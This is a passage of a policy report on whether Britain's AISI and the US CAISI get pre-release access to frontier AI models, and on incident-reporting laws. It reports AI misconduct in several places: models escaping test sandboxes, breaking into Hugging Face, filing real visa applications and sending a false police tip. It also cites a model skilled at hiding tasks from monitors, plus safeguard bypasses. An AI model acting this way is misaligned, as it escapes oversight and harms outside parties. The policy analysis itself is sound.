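The difference was large on at least one test. Anthropic asked its models to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so attacking a real user would have been harder.

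Testers could also study an older model and guess how far the new one had advanced. ENISA was in this position with Mythos 5. On some tasks, Mythos 5 would have been a good guide to the new model, Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, Mythos 5 found a flaw in 80% of attempts and Mythos 5.1 in 79%. But ENISA would have underestimated the new model's skill at attacks, since Mythos 5.1 took complete control of the program on 17 targets, up from 13 for Mythos 5. ENISA would also have overestimated how often the new model misbehaved. Ticong reported that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of Anthropic's simulation runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%.

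### Relying on American findings

AISI could ask CAISI for its findings, but their 2024 agreement doesn't oblige CAISI to answer. No public record shows whether CAISI told AISI anything about Mythos 5.1.

American findings might also miss some risks to Britain. The White House said it wanted to protect US systems, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported, so American officials would have less reason to check systems that are important mainly in Britain. Much of what they learned would still apply there, since hospitals and banks in both countries use much of the same software.

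Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, leaving AISI out also leaves the US government knowing less, because AISI might find something that CAISI missed.

### Reading the developer's report

AISI, like everyone else, could read Anthropic's system card on the day of the release. It is long and often candid. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents in cyber tests. It also reported that the model was among the best it had tested at carrying out a hidden task without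 a monitor noticing.

An official could learn a lot from this. It is far more detailed than anything AISI could have worked out in a few days using an ordinary account, and it includes measurements of the model with its safeguards off.

But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and readers can't check how. In ExploitGym, a large set of hacking tasks, Anthropic used the same model it was testing to judge whether the intended flaw had been used. Generous judging could have inflated the score. The card also left open an important question about political influence. With its safeguards removed, the model scored in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people. AISI might have been able to run a better test with volunteers.

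Anthropic used outside testers, but they didn't replace AISI in testing the model's full hacking ability. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and sent it more than 6,500 requests. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, and Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs tested whether Fable 5.1 would help an attacker, and neither found a way to make it produce a complete working attack on its own. These results are useful evidence about Fable 5.1's safeguards, but they provide little evidence of how dangerous Mythos 5.1 would be without them. The nonprofit METR instead examined the model's ability to speed up AI research.

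The card gives good reason not to rely on it alone. Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, had caught the recent cyber incidents. A partner also noticed that Fable 5.1 had used a security hole to read files outside its test environment. The partner investigated and found that the older Fable 5 had used the same hole without anyone noticing at the time.

Officials also cannot easily use the card to compare Mythos 5.1 with Astra, because none of the card's four main hacking tests uses AISI's simulated company network.

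### Asking ministers to intervene

The remaining option is political pressure, which seems to have worked in October. The reported reversal came 17 days after Politico revealed the request. If the Telegraph's account is right, Narayan's lobbying did more to restore AISI's access than AISI could have done alone.

But ministers can usually act only after someone notices a problem, and by then the model may already be out. AISI presumably knew before 1 September that it hadn't received Mythos 5.1, yet the public learned of this only through the Financial Times. Ministers also deal with Washington on other matters, such as trade and defence, and may have to give something up in return for help. US officials might not listen to a smaller country at all.

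This success may not last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the September decision "just the start of what is to come". McBride thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so any British strategy that depends on AISI for more than the next two years is "unserious". The reversal weakens that prediction but doesn't disprove it, because the White House can just as easily ask the companies to hold models back again.

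AISI's one other source of information that autumn was its work on other companies' models. Because it had tested Astra, officials already knew that a model with very strong hacking skills was about to reach the public, and they could warn British organisations without having seen Mythos 5.1. This would have helped much less if OpenAI had held back its model too, or if Anthropic's had been far ahead of the others.

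### Refusals in the United States

The press accounts of the autumn dispute don't mention any developer refusing to give CAISI a model. A company could still have refused without the public knowing, because CAISI doesn't publish a list of the models it asks for. Meta and Nvidia have no public agreement with CAISI, but they may not have refused one, since CAISI may never have asked them for a model.

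American developers have more reason to cooperate with CAISI than with AISI. They depend on the US government for contracts and permission to export, and it can put pressure on them in other ways. When the US and UK governments wanted different things in September, Anthropic seems to have done what the US government asked, although AISI had been testing its models for almost two years.

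## How voluntary is access when the US government has other powers?

No known law requires a developer to show CAISI a new model. But the US government has other ways to hurt a company that disappoints it. In June 2026 it used one to force Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a White House request to limit the release of its new model. OpenAI was apparently free to refuse, but it had just seen the government act against a competitor.

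### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to invited partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

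The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details. The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the directive a misunderstanding. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the company tested other models,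 several less capable ones found the same flaws and all of them could write the same exploit code. If so, shutting off Fable 5 did little for security, because an attacker could get the same help from other models. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and its June statement doesn't address the alleged refusal.

Anthropic had already given the government access to Fable 5. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping the company test the model's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. The government stopped the model even though Anthropic had done what developers are expected to do under the voluntary system.

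### The legal power behind it

The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies can send abroad. It sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

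The directive can be lawful only if using a model over the internet counts as an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who types a question and reads the answer hasn't received the technology, since the weights and code stay with Anthropic. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it had classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the directive applied to all foreign nationals.

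The government's best reply is probably that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But according to the essay, people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though with difficulty, and the rules don't treat sharing the program as releasing its source code.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and found the legal framework at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. That would justify blocking those answers, but banning all foreign use would require evidence that Anthropic's filters couldn't block them. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers doubted existing law went that far.

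### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 26 June, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, roughly 100 of them according to Quartz (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 18 days offline.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department's testers apparently disagreed with its leaders, who had considered the old safeguards too weak to leave in place.

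Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things Anthropic agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report any malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The last commitment therefore resembles a reporting duty with a severe penalty. But it binds only one company, and it appears to cover what users do with a model rather than what the company has learned about the model's abilities. The published summary of the letter includes no deadline for a report.

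Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company staff working alongside the testers. It said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publication and provide computing power for government tests. Anthropic said some of this continued existing work and some was new. The pressure probably helped the government obtain the new commitments, although Anthropic had been cooperating with it on testing for nearly two years.

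### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

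OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it gave the model to a limited set of partners and shared their names with the government. Its executives told WIRED that they sent officials a list and got feedback, but couldn't explain how the White House made its choices (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress cites that phrase as evidence of a licensing system.

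In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI publicly but politely argued that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company described the limited release as a short-term step and the best route to a wider release.

It's unclear how much the action against Anthropic influenced OpenAI. Axios' source said that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before the directive, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI might well have accepted a short delay anyway. But the government made the request less than two weeks after shutting off Anthropic's models, and before finishing the voluntary framework meant to handle such cases. OpenAI also openly disliked the process it accepted.

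### Who chooses the trusted partners?

The White House had been trying to influence who could use these models since the spring, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's agreement before adding partners to their early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

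A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that companies deal with it by choice. Quartz quotes the official as saying that the companies alone decide the "timing and scope" of a release. CNBC's source also said that GOLD EAGLE, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, would decide who got access. That part may be wrong, since K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out that the clearinghouse's launch didn't affect the separate framework for pre-release access.

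The evidence for the approvals themselves is better. The government withheld from Protect Democracy the messages that cleared trusted partners, the earliest of which is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch. The official's denial could still be literally true if officials cleared only the early partners and left the public launch to the company. But a developer that can't choose its first customers doesn't fully control the "scope" of a release.

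Partners face uncertainty too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies that are eager to join the whitelist but don't know how membership works. A bank or security firm that wants early access therefore has its own reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

### Why a developer might offer access without a duty

A company can conclude that cooperation is wise without any threat about testing, if it sees that the government can hurt it and might do so. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls the June directive "a reminder that what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

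Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day, and a government review would delay its launch by five days, costing the developer $50 million. If refusing the review brought a one-in-three chance of an 18-day shutdown like Fable 5's, the expected loss would be 18 × $10 million ÷ 3, or $60 million. The developer would lose less by accepting the review, even though no law required it.

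A company that refuses access also risks losing contracts. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. By April, Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts, and military contractors had orders to remove its software from their military work, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). A presidential directive of 5 June then ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Both actions showed that a company could lose business over a disagreement with one part of the government, although neither was about access for testers.

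Public criticism also matters, especially to companies preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic and OpenAI both were. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls and said they proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Companies can also benefit from cooperating. RUSI notes that military and intelligence contracts can be lucrative, so a developer may offer early access just to keep a good relationship with a valuable customer.

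However, fear of punishment is a reason to offer access only if access makes punishment less likely. In the example above, a company that faced the same chance of a shutdown either way would save $50 million by refusing the review. Anthropic's experience suggests that access may not reduce the risk, since it had let the government test Fable 5 and lost the model anyway. Sacks says, though, that the company got into trouble because it refused to act on a problem. A developer that believed him would expect officials to want both access for testing and compliance afterward.

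### Does pressure produce better information?

The argument for pressure is that it works quickly. Within three weeks of the directive, Anthropic had promised more access, more staff time and faster notice of jailbreaks, and OpenAI had shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do before releasing it. Congress had passed no law requiring these steps. If a model could endanger hospitals, officials may reasonably use pressure, despite its flaws, rather than wait two years for a better tool.

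Pressuring a developer into giving access doesn't guarantee that it will be candid. It can hand over a model, answer testers' questions and still keep quiet about a weakness it considers minor. It has more reason to keep quiet after seeing a competitor lose two products over a bypass that the competitor considered trivial. Outsiders would find this silence much harder to detect than a refusal to provide the model.

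Companies may become more guarded with CAISI if its staff report to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to do so informally, through a White House office, raising concerns about its independence. An engineer might speak frankly to a technical tester but more carefully if political staff with a say over the release could soon learn what was said.

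There is no public evidence that developers have become less candid. Anthropic disclosed three hacking incidents in July, and OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Both disclosures gave officials an obvious reason to intervene, though neither shows what else the companies knew. Pressure can also encourage honesty if officials punish concealment more harshly than bad news. The directive's effect on candour depends largely on whose account of it other developers believe. Sacks described it as a response to Anthropic's refusal to fix a serious problem, which would give other developers a reason to report and repair their own problems. They would have a reason to say less if they believed Anthropic, which described the directive as an overreaction to a minor problem.

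The government can also pressure rivals unequally. Anthropic received an order that took effect immediately, while OpenAI received a request and could negotiate. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. One innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not, so a request was enough to keep GPT-5.6 from spreading. But the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's label, and there is no published standard that outsiders can use to check its reasons.

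Smaller companies face a different disadvantage. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that mostly big companies have read the August framework, and that open-source developers largely missed the preview. A company that knows the rules can plan a launch around them. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, imagining a president who holds back one developer's model while approving a model from a competitor his family has invested in. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but secret criteria would make such favouritism hard to detect.

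A court could do little about most of this. When OpenAI agrees to a request, a judge has no order to overturn, and the June executive order gives companies no enforceable rights. The directive to Anthropic was a formal legal act, and a company called Legion Legaltech sued over it on 23 June. But the controls ended a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review law, so a challenger usually has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A company that wants its product available again within days has good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

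Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety rules, accepted that a government should be able to recall a dangerous model, but he called the approach to Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Anthropic likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

The pressure on developers may not last. In late June, Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to the best American models risked undercutting Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If that view prevailed, developers would have less to fear from refusing the government access, and it could lose that access even if no law or agreement changed.

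### What leverage does Britain have?

Britain has few comparable powers over OpenAI or Anthropic, which are American companies that keep their most important staff and models outside British control. Britain can restrict exports from its own territory and block some takeovers on security grounds, but neither power would let ministers demand a model from a company in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain has more power over its staff and research, though its parent company is American.

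The US government can also take away access that Britain already has. The June directive covered every foreign national and, according to Anthropic, made no exception for allied governments, so AISI's British testers presumably lost access to both models. Chatham House warned that such restrictions weaken the evidence and cooperation that countries would need in a shared crisis. When the US government asked developers in September to delay British access, AISI had no comparable leverage over them.

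Britain's best leverage is probably the quality of AISI's work. A developer gets skilled testing that it would struggle to buy, and can cite a respected name afterwards. When Anthropic defended Fable 5's safeguards in June, it listed AISI among the organisations that had tested them. AISI can't force a company to take part, but a company that wants to reassure customers has a commercial reason to.

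Ministers also control large public contracts and could favour developers that cooperate with AISI. Britain is a much smaller customer than the United States, so this would work better as an extra incentive than as a threat. Parliament could regulate models sold in Britain wherever their developers are based, and companies that took that possibility seriously might offer access to try to avoid regulation. In the longer term, Britain could depend less on American companies. RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans to help design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, though AISI wouldn't learn from it what the next American model can do.

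Publicity is the easiest form of pressure for ministers to apply. They could announce which major models AISI did not receive before release, and whether the developer or its government was responsible. That might embarrass a company into cooperating, but so far ministers have declined even to say which developers take part.

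## What would a legal reporting duty reveal that access does not?

A law requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities could alert a government months before its testers receive a model, and could cover models that developers never offer for testing. The European Union, California and New York have passed reporting laws, but these deal mostly with harm that has already happened or with the size of a model. None clearly requires a developer to tell officials promptly when a model gains a dangerous capability.

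Laws requiring incident reporting for general-purpose AI are new. By July 2025, only China and the EU had them, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Access and three reporting laws

| | Voluntary access for AISI and CAISI | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In use | In force, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
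| What triggers it | The developer offers a model | A model meets the "systemic risk" threshold, or a serious incident occurs | A critical safety incident, a new release, or the date for a summary on internal use | A critical safety incident, or the date for a summary on internal use |
| Who must act | Nobody | The model's provider | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; those with revenue above $500 million do more | Frontier developers; large ones do more |
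| What the government gets | The model, sometimes with reduced safeguards | Notice of the model, facts about incidents and, on request, test results | A short description of the incident, and summaries of internal-use risks | Much the same as California |
| Deadline | None | Two weeks for the threshold; "without undue delay" for incidents | 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; usually every three months for summaries | 72 hours for an incident, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; usually every three months for summaries |
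| Maximum penalty | None known | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Can the government check? | Yes, by testing the model | Yes, by demanding documents and access | Not routinely | Not routinely |

The EU's law is the strongest of the three. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. The Commission could learn about a model before training ends, but the amount of training computation reveals little about whether the model can hack into a bank.

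Developers of these models must also report serious incidents and possible fixes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and doesn't treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

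Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand a developer's test results and, if those are not enough, require access to the model and evaluate it. It can fine a developer that refuses. The European system therefore includes compulsory access, though the Commission uses it to investigate a problem or check compliance and doesn't test every model before release.

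California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Companies that train frontier models must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The penalty clause applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Smaller companies must still report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

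New York amended its law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, confirms that no developer has to file one until January 2027.

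The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million, while California could seek at most $1 million for one violation. A company whose model earned $10 million a day would make back California's maximum in under two and a half hours. California's fine alone therefore gives such a company little reason to report something that might delay a launch, although the risk of bad publicity could give it more.

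### Incidents and capabilities

A law can require reports of incidents (events such as a theft or an attack), capabilities (things a model could do), or both. The American state laws deal almost entirely with incidents.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
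- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

Even a serious accident may not qualify. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition, which New York and Illinois also use, to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face in July. Nobody was killed or injured, so only the deception category could apply. The models might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to finish their task. Arnold and Llerena thought it would be hardest to show that the attack materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials would often need an incident's details to decide whether the law covered it,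 but they might get them only if the company had already reported it.

Europe's definition is wider. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the Act required a report but might not cover future incidents. One possible gap is unreleased models, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI had already begun releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack. If an accident involved only an unreleased model, a company could more easily argue that the Act did not apply.

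A model can show a new capability without causing an accident. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a browser during a test, as GPT-6 Astra did, and stays inside the test environment, no incident has occurred under SB 53. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model, but it has no duty to contact the state as soon as its engineers see the result.

California's legislature apparently hoped that incident reports would also help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", as its findings put it. But its definition of an incident does not include the emergence of such capabilities. The nearest American precedent for reporting them was the duty to submit test results in President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked.

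No other federal law fills the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad American duty to disclose "alarming new capabilities" that had not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but a high score on a hacking test is unlikely to count as one.

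SB 53 could create a reporting duty indirectly. It makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they can face a penalty for breaking it. If a company's framework promised to tell the government about a dangerous capability, California could enforce that promise. In 2025, Anthropic's policy promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's second security level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). But SB 53 doesn't require a framework to include such a promise, and a company can drop one as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

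The Future of Life Institute reported in November 2025 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers had agreed to share information with one another about "capabilities of concern", though it found the details of how they do so unclear. A developer may therefore have agreed to tell its competitors about an ability that no law clearly requires it to report to officials.

### The statement of 9 October 2026

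In October, the Trump administration appeared to create a federal reporting duty when its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". In the full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), officials called notification "not optional" and a "critical national security obligation".

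The statement followed news from Anthropic that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

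The task force told all AI companies that after an incident they should disclose it immediately, repair the harm, work with the owners of the affected systems, cooperate with law enforcement and add safeguards. But its statement doesn't define an incident, set a deadline more exact than "immediately" or name an office to receive reports. Curi and colleagues noted that it also left unclear what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

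The statement probably creates no legal duty by itself. Officials would need a statute, or a rule or order authorized by one, and the task force cited none. It did refer to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading companies, apparently the September accord, which Trump had called only "morally binding".

Later events also suggest that the duty was not yet law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. The task force gave Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, the job of building a system for companies to report incidents. The meeting also began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. In mid-November, *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) still treated an incident-reporting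 regime as something Congress could create.

A company would still take a risk by ignoring the statement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described it as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. One of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead customers about safety. Anthropic had also experienced government power directly, through the export controls that took two of its models offline in June. So the statement may well produce more reports, for the same reasons that government pressure has produced more access.

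Those reports would still concern incidents. A day after the task force's meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". Hoefer explains that the term covers an AI agent that takes significant uninstructed actions and breaks its operator's controls, even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also encourages companies to share near-misses. Its definition is much wider than California's because it doesn't require harm to anyone. But a model that became ten times better at hacking and followed every instruction would cause neither a control incident nor a near-miss.

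In November the task force also discussed getting critical industries to report attacks on them that use AI, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Such reports could reveal an attack that a developer hadn't noticed, though only after it had begun.

### An invented timeline

Suppose a developer finds on day 10 that its new model can break into networks that its previous model could not. Its staff start using the new model for their own work on day 20. The government gets access on day 90, and trusted partners receive the model on day 120. Nothing goes wrong in the meantime, so there is no incident to report.

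The table shows when the government would learn of the jump. In the last column, the developer keeps the model for its own use and never shows it to partners or the public.

| Arrangement | Model goes to partners on day 120 | Model is never released |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access before release | Day 90 at the earliest; about day 97 to 104 if testers have to find the jump themselves | Never, unless the developer offers the model anyway |
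| Duty to report at release | Day 120 | Never |
| Duty to report within 15 days of discovery | Day 25 | Day 25 |

The dates for voluntary access assume that the developer says nothing before testing starts. If the developer told the testers about the jump when it gave them the model, they would know on day 90. Otherwise they would have to find it themselves, which would take one to two weeks with AISI's quickest tests.

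A duty tied to release guarantees the government a report but gives it no extra time. In this example, the report would arrive 30 days after voluntary access would have begun. It could arrive even later in Europe, because a model given only to American partners might not yet count as being on the European market.

A 15-day duty would work much better. Officials would know about the jump 65 days before they got access and 95 days before the partners received the model. They could use the time to ask for earlier access, prepare suitable tests and warn hospitals or banks. But they would still hear five days after staff began using the model. To hear before staff began, they would need a deadline of less than 10 days. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, if it applied to capabilities, they would hear on day 13.

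If the developer never releases the model, only the 15-day duty reliably informs the government, because it depends only on what the developer has discovered. Access and the release duty depend on the developer's plans for the model.

California's existing law would do less. The developer would have no incident to report within 15 days. But large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If this developer assessed the risk when its staff began using the model on day 20, the state could receive the summary any time from then until about day 110, depending on the developer's reporting schedule. The summary might arrive before pre-release access began, and the duty would apply even if the developer never released the model.

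Such a summary might not reach the federal officials who could use it best. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but the clause allowing this doesn't mention internal-use summaries. New York's law lets officials pass on both. Arnold and Llerena found such restrictions confusing, because these assessments are among the most likely sources of information about national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility.

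A law would also have to define "discovery". If an engineer saw a surprising score on day 10, a colleague repeated the test on day 18, and a committee accepted the result on day 30, the 15-day report would be due on day 25, 33 or 45, depending on which event counted. New York's law starts the 72 hours for reporting an incident when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Similar wording for capabilities would make it harder for a company to delay a report by postponing a meeting.

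### What a duty cannot do

A developer can't report an ability it hasn't discovered. If the staff in the example had missed the jump on day 10 and government testers had found it on day 100, the government would have learned of it through access before any report. The false tip in Philadelphia shows how long discovery can take. An Anthropic model sent the tip in July, but the company noticed only in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 15-day reporting deadline would have made little difference.

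A reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warned that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it carries out, it has a reason to carry out fewer or less thorough ones, so they recommended setting minimum requirements for them. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, which reduces the problem, though a company can still run weak tests.

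California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. But according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the state has no systematic way to verify that companies comply and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and these employees may be the state's best chance of learning that a company has hidden something.

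A truthful report can also be nearly useless. California asks for the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use. After the attack on Hugging Face, officials would also have wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received and how long OpenAI took to stop them. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws also don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. A report on a capability could have the same weakness, since "The model has improved at cybersecurity tasks" could be true of both a modest upgrade and a model that could attack a hospital.

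Someone in government also has to understand the report. An emergency office that is very good at organising earthquake relief may not know whether a 60% score on a hacking test is alarming. AISI and CAISI have staff who can judge this and run their own tests, but none of the three laws requires developers to send them a report.

Britain might eventually see some of the European reports. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries that have agreed to protect it, as Arnold and Llerena noted. However, the Act refers to those countries' "regulatory authorities", and AISI isn't a regulator. Britain might therefore have to receive the reports through another body, which could then ask AISI to interpret them.

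## Should access or reporting be made compulsory?

By early December 2026, neither Britain nor the US federal government had made access or reporting compulsory, though politicians in both countries had called for it. A law could require just one of the two, either by making developers report their findings to officials while leaving testing voluntary, or by giving testers a right to examine models without requiring any reports.

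### The case for voluntary access

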